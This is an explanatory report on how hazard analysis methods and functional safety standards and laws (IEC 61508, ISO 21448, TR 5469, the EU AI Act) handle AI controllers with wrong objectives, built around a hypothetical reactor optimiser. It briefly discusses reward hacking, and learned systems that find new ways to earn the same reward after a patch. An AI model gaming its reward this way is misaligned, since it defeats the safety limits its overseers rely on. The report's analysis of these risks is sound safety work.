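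The framework's case study was a neural network that detects a type of power-line ground fault that can start wildfires. Developers could easily give such a system the wrong objective. For example, if one recording in 10,000 contained a fault (an invented figure) and the developers judged the network by its accuracy, a network that never raised the alarm would be 99.99% accurate while missing every fault.

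The case study did not examine this kind of error. Schnitzer and colleagues simulated the process by interviewing the project's lead data scientist and domain expert for four hours over three sessions. They went through four entries: biased data about people, sensitivity to noise, transparency for users, and changes in the data over time. They dismissed bias because the network used only voltage and current readings, and proposed measures for the other three. They reported no results from carrying out those measures, so the interviews show that engineers can follow the process but not that it makes a power grid safer.

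### How many hazards do the methods find?

The best numerical comparison comes from Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's experiment with 21 students at the University of Stuttgart. Three groups of seven analysed the software of train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system. Each group used a different method on each system, and no two groups used the same method on the same system. The figures below are averages.

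| Method | Share of all reported safety requirements | Share of requirement types | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |

The students wrote almost twice as many requirements with STPA as with fault trees, and took about a third longer. The differences in the first column were statistically significant.

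Abdulkhaleq and Wagner calculated the first column by dividing the number of requirements from each method by the total from all three. A method would therefore score higher if it led students to write more requirements, important or not, so the column does not measure how many of the real hazards they found. The results also come from only nine group reports, by people with little experience of safety analysis, and none of the three systems had a learned objective.

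Sulaman and colleagues, however, found that FMEA and STPA gave similar results when applied to a car's collision-avoidance system. Their study was qualitative and covered one system, so it does not refute the experiment, but it suggests that STPA's advantage may depend on the analysts and the system. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner describe an earlier comparison in which Leveson and colleagues found that STPA identified hazards in an aircraft's wheel brakes that the industry's standard process had missed, though this evidence is not independent because Leveson invented STPA.

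*Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods* (Zio, 2022) assessed how applicable the four methods were to automatic emergency braking and discussed combining them. A combination makes sense for the reactor because STPA is the most likely of the four to expose the wrong penalty, a fault tree can calculate the resulting rupture rate, and FMEA can check the shutdown that has to cope with the excursions.

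No study has yet measured how often any of these methods finds a wrong objective. A good test would compare the hazards that analysts predicted with those that appeared over a system's lifetime, as *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) suggests for hazard analysis in general. Researchers could get an answer sooner by giving teams objectives with planted errors, such as those Pan and colleagues used, and counting how many of the errors each team found.

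### Blind spots and out-of-date analyses

Every method depends on somebody imagining the hazard, although guide words and diagrams can help. Uber's test car hit a woman crossing away from a crosswalk because its designers had not considered jaywalkers, and a team that also overlooked jaywalkers could have filled in an STPA table without mentioning them. Hazards from optimisers are harder to imagine, because optimisers can find strategies that no human operator would try. RL-STPA helps by having engineers observe what a trained system does, but only in the conditions they choose to test.

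Results also vary between teams. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that analysts' values and assumptions affect the outcome, and recommend comparing lists from several analysts chosen to be diverse. The National Academies suggest having several teams write requirements independently, and treat good agreement between them as an important sign that the requirements are valid. Agreement is weaker evidence if the teams have the same training. For example, three groups of control engineers might all accept €1 million as the cost of a shutdown, while an insurer would ask about the cost of a rupture.

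Retraining can make a sound hazard analysis obsolete. Rismani and colleagues describe losses that arise when retraining, updates or wider use outpace existing safeguards, and they advise updating the analysis as the system changes. The National Academies expect many AI systems to need regular retraining because they will keep encountering things that were not in their training data.

A small change can invalidate an analysis. Suppose the reactor's engineers set a penalty of €4.3 million, and their analysis correctly concludes that the controller will choose A. They later retrain it with a dial that allows any setting between A and B. The objective is the same, but the controller now chooses a setting that results in about 0.12 excursions a year, above the limit of 0.1.

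Repeating a full analysis after every update may be impractical. In another case study, on image generators, Rismani and colleagues report that one analyst needed 10 to 12 hours to analyze a single stage of the system. A plant that retrains its controller every night could not finish a full analysis after each update. Its engineers could instead record the assumptions behind each conclusion, such as "the controller has only two settings" or "the product's price stays within 10% of today's", and repeat the relevant part of the analysis when an assumption stops being true.

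## Do established functional safety standards cover a wrong objective?

The hazard analysis of the reactor produced a requirement of no more than 0.1 excursions a year. Functional safety standards set out how a company should build equipment that meets such a requirement, check it and keep it working for decades. They require engineers to specify a safety system correctly, but they offer no method for showing that an objective is correct. In process plants, the optimiser is also often not part of the safety system.

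### How IEC 61508 works

IEC 61508 dates from 1998 and applies to any industry that relies on electrical, electronic or programmable equipment for safety. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, reports that when programmable controllers arrived in the 1980s, many engineers questioned whether these devices should replace simple relays in safety systems. Software faults could stay hidden for long periods, and software was easier to change than wiring. Engineers now raise similar objections to learned controllers.

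The standard divides the life of a safety system into 16 phases, which fall into five groups.

| Phases | Work | In the reactor example |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Analyse hazards and risks, set safety requirements, and divide them among protective systems | Set the limit on ruptures and decide how reliable the shutdown must be |
| 6–8 | Plan operation, validation and installation | Decide how often to test the shutdown |
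| 9–11 | Specify and build the protective systems | Build the shutdown |
| 12–13 | Install everything and validate it as a whole | Test the shutdown on the finished plant |
| 14–16 | Operate, modify and finally dismantle | Record failures, and return to an earlier phase before making changes |

Analysts begin with the "equipment under control", which here is the reactor, and its ordinary control system, which here is the AI controller. They estimate the risk from the two together, before counting any safety system, and divide it by the tolerable risk. The result is the risk reduction factor:

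$$\text{Setting A: } \frac{0.02}{0.0005} = 40 \qquad \text{Setting B: } \frac{0.4}{0.0005} = 800$$

If the shutdown has to provide all of this reduction, it may fail on at most 1 demand in 40 (0.025) at setting A and 1 in 800 (0.00125) at setting B. Engineers then look up the safety integrity level (SIL) whose range contains the figure.

| SIL | Low demand: probability of failing when needed | High or continuous demand: dangerous failures per hour |
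|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.000001 to 0.00001 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.0000001 to 0.000001 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 0.00000001 to 0.0000001 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 0.000000001 to 0.00000001 |

A reactor that always runs at A needs a SIL 1 shutdown, while one that runs at B needs SIL 2. The existing shutdown fails on 0.005 of demands, which is within SIL 2 but four times the failure rate allowed for B. Because each level covers a tenfold range, engineers who compared only the levels would wrongly conclude that the shutdown was adequate for B.

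The figures in the table provide little information about systematic failures, such as those caused by a wrong specification. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the standard's third edition, acknowledges that the probability of these failures generally cannot be quantified. It still allows a company to claim the target figure for a safety function if the company has met all the standard's requirements.

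Many of those requirements become stricter as the SIL rises. They cover working methods, software tools, testing, and the amount of spare hardware. For example, Lundteigen reports that ABB lets customers program its safety controllers with sequence charts only up to SIL 2, and bans loops in one of the text languages. Such rules help engineers build what the specification describes, but a simple, well-tested program can still correctly implement a wrong specification.

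### Written requirements and reward functions

Engineers write a safety requirements specification before detailed design begins. For process plants, it must include the safe state, the reading that triggers each safety function, the time allowed for a response, and the expected sources and frequency of demands, among other items. Lundteigen gives a sample requirement that a high-pressure trip must happen within 500 milliseconds. An engineer can trace that requirement to a sensor, a piece of code, a valve and a timed test.

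A reward function represents requirements only indirectly. The reactor's objective subtracts a penalty for each excursion but does not include the limit of 0.1 excursions a year. Whether the controller stays within that limit depends on the size of the penalty, the price of the product, the available settings and the accuracy of the simulator. A reviewer who matched each requirement to a term in the objective would find the excursion penalty and might not check whether the controller meets the limit.

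According to IET, engineers can trace a conventional system's misbehaviour back to a safety function, even if the specification was incomplete. With AI, they may be unable to explain the behaviour or identify the missing case. IET recommends using conventional methods to specify what users need, whatever technology will meet the need, and warns against deriving the specification from whatever data happens to be available. Following this advice would give the reactor a specified limit on excursions, but somebody would still have to show that the trained controller stays within it.

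Reward functions are at least easier to review than training data, which may include millions of examples. A reward function may fit on one page, and an engineer can calculate which outcomes it scores higher, as Knox and colleagues did for crashes and parked cars.

### Why a plant optimiser may escape review

Equipment manufacturers mostly use IEC 61508. Plant owners and engineering firms use IEC 61511, which adapts IEC 61508 to the process industry and is written for users who assemble safety systems largely from products with certificates or a documented record of use. The safety system consists of the sensors, logic and valves that carry out functions such as automatic shutdown. A separate control system runs the plant from minute to minute and normally includes any optimiser.

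This classification determines how much scrutiny the objective gets. IEC 61508 does not apply to a system whose required reliability is below SIL 1, if that system alone can reduce the risk to a tolerable level. Companies also do not usually apply the standard's lifecycle to a controller they do not rely on for safety. They can therefore install an optimiser as an ordinary controller without anyone checking its objective against the safety requirements.

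The IEC draft covers safety-related control systems as well as protection systems. Lundteigen gives machinery and railway signalling as fields where safety often depends on continuous control, so the standard covers their control functions. In principle, the reactor's controller also belongs in the safety review if the plant relies on it to stay at setting A.

A team could miss this when using layers of protection analysis, a common way of setting SILs. The team takes the frequency of an event that could start an accident and multiplies it by the probability that each protective layer fails. An ordinary control system can count as a layer, but the team must assume that it fails at least 10% of the time. The control system doesn't count as a layer if it starts the event.

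Suppose that at setting B a cooling pump slows 0.4 times a year, and that each time the pressure rises to the shutdown level unless the controller switches to A. A team that trusts the controller to switch, and gives it the full credit allowed, calculates

$$0.4 \times 0.1 \times 0.005 = 0.0002 \text{ ruptures a year}$$

which is within the limit of 0.0005. But if the objective favours B even with a slow pump, the controller never switches. The 0.1 should be 1, and the true rate is 0.002. The 10% rule is a sensible allowance for a controller that sometimes breaks down, but it doesn't protect against one that reliably makes the wrong choice.

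The team would get the right answer if it listed "the controller prefers B" as a cause of excursions. The method allows this, but typical examples do not encourage it. In Lundteigen's worked example, a tank is at risk because a control valve closes when it should not, and analysts used to such examples will look for equipment failures.

Later changes can also receive uneven attention. Engineers who want to change the pressure at which the shutdown acts may have to revise the hazard analysis. But reducing the penalty in the optimiser's objective might go through only the company's ordinary change procedure, even though it could move the reactor from A to B and increase the rupture rate twentyfold.

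Engineers can notice the problem by comparing recorded demands with the expected frequency in the safety specification. If they specified 0.02 excursions a year and then recorded two in five years, they would have good reason to investigate, since the probability of this at setting A is about 1 in 200.

### Road vehicles: when the design itself is unsafe

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles and replaces SILs with automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), from A to D. Abbaspour and colleagues reproduce the table that engineers use. They rate each hazardous event for severity (1 to 3), for exposure, meaning how often the situation arises (1 to 4), and for how hard it is for people to control (1 to 3). The table gives the same results as adding the three numbers:

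| Total | Level |
|---|---|
| 10 | ASIL D |
| 9 | ASIL C |
| 8 | ASIL B |
| 7 | ASIL A |
| 6 or less | Quality management only |

An event in the last row needs only a company's normal quality procedures. Unintended airbag deployment is a level D risk.

According to ISO's *Road vehicles* (2021), a draft of ISO 21448, the older ISO 26262 assumes that a vehicle's intended function is safe and addresses hazards from malfunctions that make the vehicle depart from it. Ford's cruise control ignored stationary cars at high speed because Ford had designed it to, so an analysis limited to malfunctions would not have flagged that behavior.

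ISO published ISO 21448 in 2022 to cover the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). The standard treats insufficiencies of specification as a source of hazard separate from limits on performance, such as a camera that cannot see through fog. In the draft's definition, an insufficient specification leads to hazardous behaviour when combined with a triggering condition. In the Ford crashes, the triggering condition was a stationary car in the lane.

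The draft comes close to describing a wrong objective. Its examples of causes include decision-making algorithms that behave unexpectedly and differences between what a system does and what people expect of it. It also applies these ideas to machine learning. It acknowledges that such problems could be called systematic faults, but treats them separately because they need different remedies from those in ISO 26262.

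ISO 21448 also covers some hazards that ISO 26262 leaves to quality management. For example, an event rated 2 on all three scales has a total of 6, so ISO 26262 requires no special safety measures. Abbaspour and colleagues explain that under ISO 21448, developers must examine the remaining risk further if the event could injure someone and people cannot generally control it, even if the situation is rare.

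Developers set a criterion for how much remaining risk is acceptable. They may require the system to be at least as safe as a competent human driver, or use traffic statistics to set a maximum number of accidents per kilometre. Such a criterion helps reveal a misspecified objective because it does not depend on the reward. A car trained on the invented objective that allowed a crash every 25 km would score well in training but fail this test.

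### Four areas of scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous.

| Area | Scenario | Possible example | What developers do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known, not hazardous | Following a moving car in daylight | Keep it safe when the design changes |
| 2 | Known, hazardous | Approaching a stationary car that the cruise control will ignore | Change the function, restrict its use, or show that the remaining risk is acceptable |
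| 3 | Unknown, hazardous | A pedestrian crossing where the designers expected none | Search for it, and estimate how much risk remains |
| 4 | Unknown, not hazardous | An odd but harmless vehicle parked off the road | Nothing, until testing happens to reveal it |

The aim is to make areas 2 and 3 small enough to accept. For area 2, developers look for weaknesses and the conditions that trigger them, modify the design, and test the sensors, planning software, brakes, steering and complete vehicle. Ford could have shrunk area 2 by allowing hands-free driving only at speeds where the cruise control responded to stationary cars.

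Developers cannot list what is in area 3, so they explore it through long road trials and simulation. Each discovery moves a scenario into area 2, where they can work on it. They continue to monitor for incidents after the vehicle goes on sale. Road trials find rare scenarios slowly. Cruise's cars, for example, had driven more than 5 million miles before one dragged a pedestrian.

A learned objective complicates this in two ways. If a test exposes bad behaviour, developers can add a rule against it without changing the objective that produced it, so the next version may find another way to earn the same reward. Retraining can also make a scenario in area 1 hazardous again, because the new policy may handle it differently. Developers would have to repeat old tests after each update, including those the car had always passed.

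The draft's annexes cover topics including machine learning, the use of STPA, and how to specify a driving policy, which the draft defines as the strategy and rules for acceptable control actions. One annex works through an acceptable rate of false activations for automatic emergency braking. Ford and Uber both faced this trade-off between needless braking and missed hazards, and developers who set the rate openly have to justify it. But people still choose the rate, and scenario tests show only how a car behaves in the scenarios tested, not whether its objective would favour safe behaviour everywhere else.

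### Is there an equivalent for industry?

The published standard covers only vehicles in series production, excluding mopeds, according to ISO's catalogue entry, *Road vehicles* (2022). It also excludes established functions, such as airbags, that already have trusted test methods. ISO lists the standard as due for revision.

No IEC or ISO standard appears to serve the same purpose for process plants. IET mentions SOTIF as something to consider when analysing AI in any safety-related system, so plant engineers can use the approach but don't have to. Its four areas would apply easily to a plant. For the reactor, running at B with a slow cooling pump is a known hazardous scenario, and an untried feedstock may create unknown ones.

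Plant engineers could argue that they need such a standard less than carmakers do. A reactor's shutdown system responds to high pressure whatever the cause, including a badly chosen objective. A car at 70 mph has no safe state it can reach immediately, since stopping dead in traffic is dangerous. The argument holds only for hazards that the shutdown system can detect, and only if the optimiser does not trigger it too often.

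### What IEC 61508 says about AI

The current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, discourages AI in safety functions. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from the chipmaker Analog Devices, reports that the software part of the standard lists AI as "not recommended" above SIL 1 and makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1. Lundteigen says that the 2010 edition does not permit AI. Both summaries are broader than the entry in the standard, which concerns AI used to correct faults. "Not recommended" is also weaker than a ban, since developers can use the technique if they justify it to their assessor.

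Lundteigen lists four properties that would be hard to demonstrate for AI software: a correct specification, freedom from built-in design faults, simplicity, and predictable behaviour. These difficulties are good reasons to keep a neural network out of an emergency shutdown system. But the restrictions on AI apply to safety functions, so they have little effect on an optimiser that the company classes as ordinary control. A plant that bans AI from its shutdown system could therefore still use an AI controller whose behaviour determines how often that system has to act.

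The third edition of IEC 61508 is nearly finished. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) records that voting on Part 1, the general requirements, closed on 13 November 2026, and still lists the document as in development. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. Until then, the 2010 edition remains in force.

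The new edition will be clearer about which AI it covers. The 2025 draft sorts algorithms into classes by how far existing safety methods can deal with them, an approach taken from ISO/IEC TR 5469. The draft of Part 1 covers class I, and class II if developers also meet a separate AI specification. It does not cover class III algorithms, although engineers can still assign a SIL to the hardware that runs them.

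Two other changes could help catch a wrong objective. The new edition has more detailed competence requirements and sets minimum levels of independence for those who verify, validate and assess a safety system. An outsider is more likely than the control engineer to ask where a penalty of €1 million came from. But these requirements also apply to safety-related systems, so a company would have to include the optimiser in the review before anyone independent looked at it.

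### Is a demand for a correct specification enough?

A defender of the existing standards can point out that they already forbid the error made with the reactor. The risk analysis has to include the control system, the safety requirements have to reflect the tolerable risk, and validation has to test the finished plant against those requirements. Engineers who chose a penalty without comparing the resulting excursion rate with the limit did not do this work properly. On this view, companies that install optimisers need to apply the existing standards more carefully, and a new standard would not make their engineers do so.

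Critics can reply that an instruction to get the specification right is of limited use without a way to check it. IEC describes its standard as a framework with example techniques, and leaves companies to decide how to set SILs. For software, the standard offers tables of recommended methods, such as static analysis and strict programming languages. It has no comparable method for checking whether a reward function ranks outcomes as the public would, or whether it will still do so when prices change. IEC's list of the main changes to Part 1 does not include one either.

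The critics are right about the missing method, but the defenders' point matters more for the reactor because its error was simple. A team that followed the lifecycle would have had a numerical limit to compare with the controller's expected behaviour. A driving objective with a dozen terms is harder to check because no single limit captures what people want from a car, so engineers need additional methods, such as the checks Knox and colleagues proposed.

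Accident data does not show how well the standards prevent specification errors. HSE's 44% figure for such errors predates IEC 61508 by three years. A similar count for plants built under the standard would help, especially if it separated faulty specifications for safety systems from those for ordinary control.

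## What do standards and laws written for AI add?

IEC 61508 has no method for checking a reward function, and newer documents written for AI only partly address this. Some describe the problem well, and one warns about reward hacking by name, but none appears to prescribe a way of showing that an objective is right. Most are also voluntary, several are still drafts, and the EU's main rules for AI in products do not apply yet.

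A document's type determines how much force it has. A technical report only provides information. Technical specifications and publicly available specifications (PAS) can contain requirements, but a company must meet them only if it claims to follow the document or if a contract or law requires it to. An EU regulation binds companies directly.

### ISO/IEC TR 5469

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, is a technical report that deals with three uses of AI:

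- AI inside a safety function, such as a neural network that decides when to shut down a reactor
- AI that controls equipment while conventional safety functions guard it, as in the reactor example
- AI as a tool for designing safety functions

The report then grades each application by how closely the AI is connected to a safety function. The examples below are illustrations.

| Level | Role of the AI | Possible example |
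|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety system, and able to make its decisions | A network that triggers the shutdown |
| A2 | Part of a safety system, but unable to make its decisions | A network that checks the shutdown's sensors for faults |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A tool that generates the shutdown logic |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot decide automatically | A tool that helps design an alarm display |
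| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | The reactor's controller |
| D | Outside the safety function and isolated from it | A sales forecast on a separate network |

Level C is the most relevant level when an objective is wrong. ISO/IEC's example is AI that changes how often a safety system has to act. The reactor's controller does this when it moves from setting A to setting B, which raises demands on the shutdown from 0.02 to 0.4 a year. A company that used the scheme would have to assign its optimiser a level and could not leave it out as ordinary control.

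The boundary of level C is hard to apply to the reactor's controller, however. According to a note in the report, the level includes techniques that clearly reduce risk further and whose failure is not critical to keeping the risk acceptable. The controller doesn't fit that description, because if it picks B, the rupture rate is four times the tolerable rate. Engineers could reasonably argue that a plant that relies on its controller to stay at A is using the controller as a safety function, which would put it in level A1.

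The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Developers can build and review class I technology using existing functional safety standards. Class II technology needs additional methods, and no adequate methods are known for class III. A system's class depends on how well engineers can examine it, not on whether its objective is right. A few lines of code that compare two scores and select the higher one would probably be class I, but with a penalty of €1 million per excursion, they would still select B.

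The risk factors in TR 5469 include the degree of automation, explainability, changing surroundings, malicious inputs, and the maturity of the technology. Two others, vague specifications and problems with learning from an environment, come closest to a misspecified objective. ISO/IEC also warns that a system that keeps learning from observations may give too much weight to common cases and overlook extreme but critical ones. A controller learning on the real reactor would face this problem because about two years in three at setting B pass without an excursion.

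TR 5469 provides methods only for AI used in protective devices, which IEC 61508 ranks second among ways to reduce risk, after inherently safe design and before information for users. Removing setting B from the controller's options is arguably inherently safe design, so the report may not cover the fix that engineers should normally consider first.

### Ladkin's criticism

Ladkin (2024), a system-safety specialist, argues in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that TR 5469 does not fit AI controllers. TR 5469 describes AI as typically combining a model, which holds knowledge, with an algorithm, which uses the model to produce an output such as a prediction. According to TR 5469, the algorithm usually contains little knowledge of the application's goals, so engineers can often assure it the same way they assure other software.

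Ladkin compares this description with adaptive control, in which a neural network modifies a controller's commands. In one NASA project, a network translated an airliner pilot's usual inputs into changes in engine thrust, so that the crew could fly without working control surfaces. Such a network outputs commands instead of predictions. It also embodies the application's goals, and a wrong command can cause harm directly. Ladkin concludes that TR 5469 does not adequately address the functional safety of adaptive controllers.

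One could reply that Ladkin has matched the parts wrongly, because TR 5469's description fits better if the trained network is the model and the code that runs it is the algorithm. Ladkin also acknowledges that TR 5469 gives a prediction as only one example of an output, and did not examine others.

The criticism is harder to answer for model predictive control, where the objective is part of the algorithm rather than the model. A reviewer who treated the algorithm as ordinary software might confirm that it optimises its objective correctly without asking whether that objective is the right one.

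Ladkin suggests judging AI components by their precision, accuracy and traceability, where accuracy means that a model's answers match the real world. These properties would not reveal a wrong objective either, because a reactor controller could perfectly predict the excursion rate at both settings and still choose setting B.

The drafters do not appear to have published a reply. Ladkin also points out that although TR 5469 contains no requirements, courts and other organisations treat such documents as a guide to accepted professional practice. After an accident, a company might therefore have to explain why it never considered its optimiser's effect on the shutdown.

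### ISO/IEC TS 22440

ISO and IEC are turning the report into a technical specification, TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. A joint working group brings together ISO/IEC's committee on AI and IEC's committee on functional safety, according to the *New Work Item Proposal* from BSI, Britain's national standards body.

No part of ISO/IEC 22440 appears to have been published by December 2026. Part 1 contains the requirements, which were registered in May 2024 according to the public project record (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1*). Part 2 contains the guidance and began as a separate proposal. Part 3 contains the examples and had reached the committee draft stage, at which national bodies comment on a text. The comment period closed on 11 April 2026 (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI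 systems — Part 3*). ELISA (2026), a project on using Linux in safety-critical products, still listed 22440 as a draft in June.

The delay affects the new edition of IEC 61508. The draft of that edition requires a separate AI specification for class II algorithms, and TS 22440 is the obvious candidate. If the new edition comes out before TS 22440, developers of those algorithms may have to wait for the requirements they need.

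DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's summary of Part 1, lists the same three uses of AI as TR 5469, including conventional safety functions that guard a system that uses AI. The requirements will cover risk factors, processes, methods and architectures. The summary does not mention objectives or rewards, although the requirements on risk factors could cover them.

Kindermann (2025), a participant in the work who heads functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, described its direction in a message to a safety mailing list, *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*. He wrote that AI developers need to learn about requirement management, configuration management and solid proof that a concept is valid. He noted that some people want only light regulation of systems that provide less risk reduction than SIL 1, but he worried about developers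 who feed data into a system and cheer when it behaves nicely. Plant optimisers often have no SIL, so they would benefit from the discipline he describes if the specification covers them.

### Road vehicles

Carmakers already have a published specification, ISO/PAS 8800 (*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, 2024). Developers use it alongside ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that ISO/PAS 8800 adapts the ISO 26262 process by assigning safety requirements to the AI system itself.

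As Abbaspour and colleagues describe it, developers first construct a safety argument and define the AI system's safety requirements. They derive the requirements from what the system has to do, the vehicle's safety requirements, the range of inputs the system may receive, hazard analysis, and weaknesses found in operation. They then manage the data, train the model, and test it against the requirements.

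Like the acceptance criteria in ISO 21448, these tests can expose a wrong objective indirectly. They work less well when the requirements leave out the same thing as the objective. For example, if Uber's designers had left jaywalkers out of both the reward and the safety requirements, the car could have passed every test. Updating the requirements to address weaknesses found in operation would help, but only after somebody had noticed those weaknesses, possibly because of an accident.

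ISO/PAS 8800 does not bind carmakers by itself. They can choose to conform to it, and customers can require suppliers to do so.

### The Safety-Critical Systems Club

The Safety-Critical Systems Club (2022), a British professional network, gives the most direct guidance on reward functions. Its document on autonomous systems lists "objectives", or things a developer should demonstrate, such as objective measurement of performance. The rest of this section calls them assurance goals to avoid confusion with the quantity that a system optimises.

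The club advises, under the goal on measuring performance, that a reward function should encourage the desired behaviour without leaving loopholes for reward hacking. It tells developers, under the goal on choosing an algorithm, to consider how the loss function relates to the intended behaviour. It also distinguishes a simulator that returns the wrong reward from a reward that does not match the behaviour people want.

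The club suggests training a system in one simulator and evaluating it in another. For the reactor, this would reveal an error in the simulator but not one in the penalty. Suppose the first simulator underestimates excursions at B by a factor of ten and the second is accurate. The scores below are in millions of euros a year.

| Penalty per excursion | First simulator | Second simulator | What the engineers learn |
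|---|---|---|---|
| €5 million | A 7.90, B 9.40 | A 7.90, B 7.60 | The simulators disagree, so one must be wrong |
| €1 million | A 7.98, B 9.56 | A 7.98, B 9.20 | Both favour B, so nothing looks wrong |

To find the second problem, the engineers would have to compare the excursion rate with the limit of 0.1 a year instead of comparing scores. This is consistent with the club's guidance, which says that developers' performance measures should relate directly to requirements passed down from the wider system. The guidance doesn't include a test for the reward function, but developers could use the eight checks from Knox and colleagues.

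The Safety-Critical Systems Club expects developers to provide evidence that they have met each goal, or to justify treating it superficially. Its guidance therefore comes closest, of the documents discussed here, to calling for evidence that an objective is right. But the guidance is voluntary, and in 2022 the club did not yet consider the goals "proven through use". The wording may have changed in the 2024 version, *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4*.

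### Robots and aircraft

ISO revised its industrial robot standard, ISO 10218, in 2025. One part covers the robot and the other covers the cell in which it works. The standard applies to industrial robots whether or not they use AI, and relies on measures such as protective stops and speed limits. These measures do not show that a robot's objective is right, but they can protect a worker from a robot whose controller is optimising the wrong quantity, provided that the designers anticipated the dangerous movement.

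Aviation's main AI standard has not yet been published. ELISA reported in June 2026 that two industry standards bodies, EUROCAE and SAE, planned to publish it at the end of the year under the joint number ED-324/ARP6983. The same groups published a statement of concerns about AI in aeronautical safety systems in 2021.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. Most of the Act's duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including some that serve as safety components. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which includes safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. It can also qualify through the EU product safety laws listed in Annex I, if the product needs an independent assessment.

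A company that supplies a high-risk system must identify foreseeable risks to health and safety, reduce them, and test the system against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance. It also has duties on data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The technical documentation must state what the system optimises and explain the main design choices and the assumptions behind them.

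The documentation requirement is the closest the Act comes to regulating an objective. If it applied to the reactor, the company would have to write down that the controller maximises earnings minus €1 million per excursion. The risk assessment would cover ruptures, and the test threshold could be 0.1 excursions a year. An assessor with this information could work out that the controller would choose B and exceed the threshold. But the Act does not require that calculation, and a company could describe its objective accurately without showing that the objective is right.

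The Act may not cover a plant optimiser at all. As adopted in 2024, it defined a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure or malfunction endangers people or property. A controller that maximises earnings may not perform a safety function, and it has not malfunctioned in the usual sense if it picks B as specified. Chemical production is not on the list of sensitive uses either. The Act more clearly covers an AI that helps to protect a power grid. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the European Commission has published guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, but they are drafts and do not settle the question.

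### The new dates and the Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The law firm CMS attributes the delay to late standards and guidance and to the slow creation of national authorities. These are the dates in force as of December 2026:

| Rules | Original date | Current date |
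|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act duties for sensitive uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act duties for AI in products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the amending law also moved machinery from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B, which covers products regulated mainly through sector-specific law. The AI Act's technical duties for high-risk systems therefore no longer apply directly to machinery. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with workplace risks, says in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* that a manufacturer should not in principle need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

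The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), includes rules on AI. Manufacturers must consider hazards that could arise as a machine's behaviour evolves. A machine with "self-evolving" behaviour must not act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time to keep it safe. If a self-evolving component uses machine learning to perform a safety function, an independent body must assess it.

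These rules would catch some effects of a wrong objective but miss others. For example, the press controller that maximises parts per hour shortens the pause in which a worker clears the press. This does not break the rule that keeps a machine within its task and movement space. The manufacturer's general risk assessment should identify the danger of crushing the worker's hand. But if the company classes the controller as ordinary production software, independent assessment of AI safety functions may not cover it.

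According to an official summary published by the Northern Ireland Assembly, the Commission must add the relevant AI Act requirements to the Machinery Regulation through further legislation. The added requirements must reflect the Act's main duties, including risk management and technical documentation. The Commission's wording of the documentation rules will determine whether machine makers have to record what their systems optimise.

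People disagree about whether the change weakens protection. The Northern Ireland Assembly document reports that industry welcomed it as a simplification. The Turkish trade paper Gazete Makina calls the move to Section B alarming and reports earlier warnings that the reforms would weaken the definition of a safety component. A single set of machinery rules could make thorough assessment easier, since machinery engineers already know how presses and robots injure people. The critics' case is stronger for the period before the Commission acts, when manufacturers will have to follow the Machinery Regulation's own AI rules but not the fuller duties of the AI Act.

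### How standards support EU law

EU product laws usually state what a product must achieve and leave the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU has published a standard's reference in its *Official Journal*, a product that meets the standard has a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities assume it satisfies the legal requirements the standard covers unless they find evidence that it doesn't. A manufacturer may use another method, but then has to show that the product meets the law.

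Publication by ISO is not enough for TR 5469 or ISO/PAS 8800 to create this presumption. According to the Northern Ireland Assembly summary, machinery manufacturers can rely on standards or common specifications written for the AI Act until AI-specific ones for machinery are ready. But the AI Act standards are late. In December 2025, the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* reported that the responsible committee had a new delivery calendar with strict time limits for resolving comments, and that the dates could still change.

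The presumption could also cover a system with the wrong objective. If a harmonised standard required companies to document the objective but not to compare the resulting behaviour with a risk limit, a company could meet the standard by documenting an objective with a penalty of €1 million. If the standard also required the comparison, the presumption would be much better evidence of safety.

### A contrasting regulator

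The United Nations' vehicle regulation forum, WP.29, has taken a slower, sector-specific approach. An informal expert group has defined terms, listed uses of AI in regulated safety systems and begun a reference document. The group asked for more time, until June 2027, to finish the document in GlobalAutoRegs' *AI informal group status report to WP.29*.

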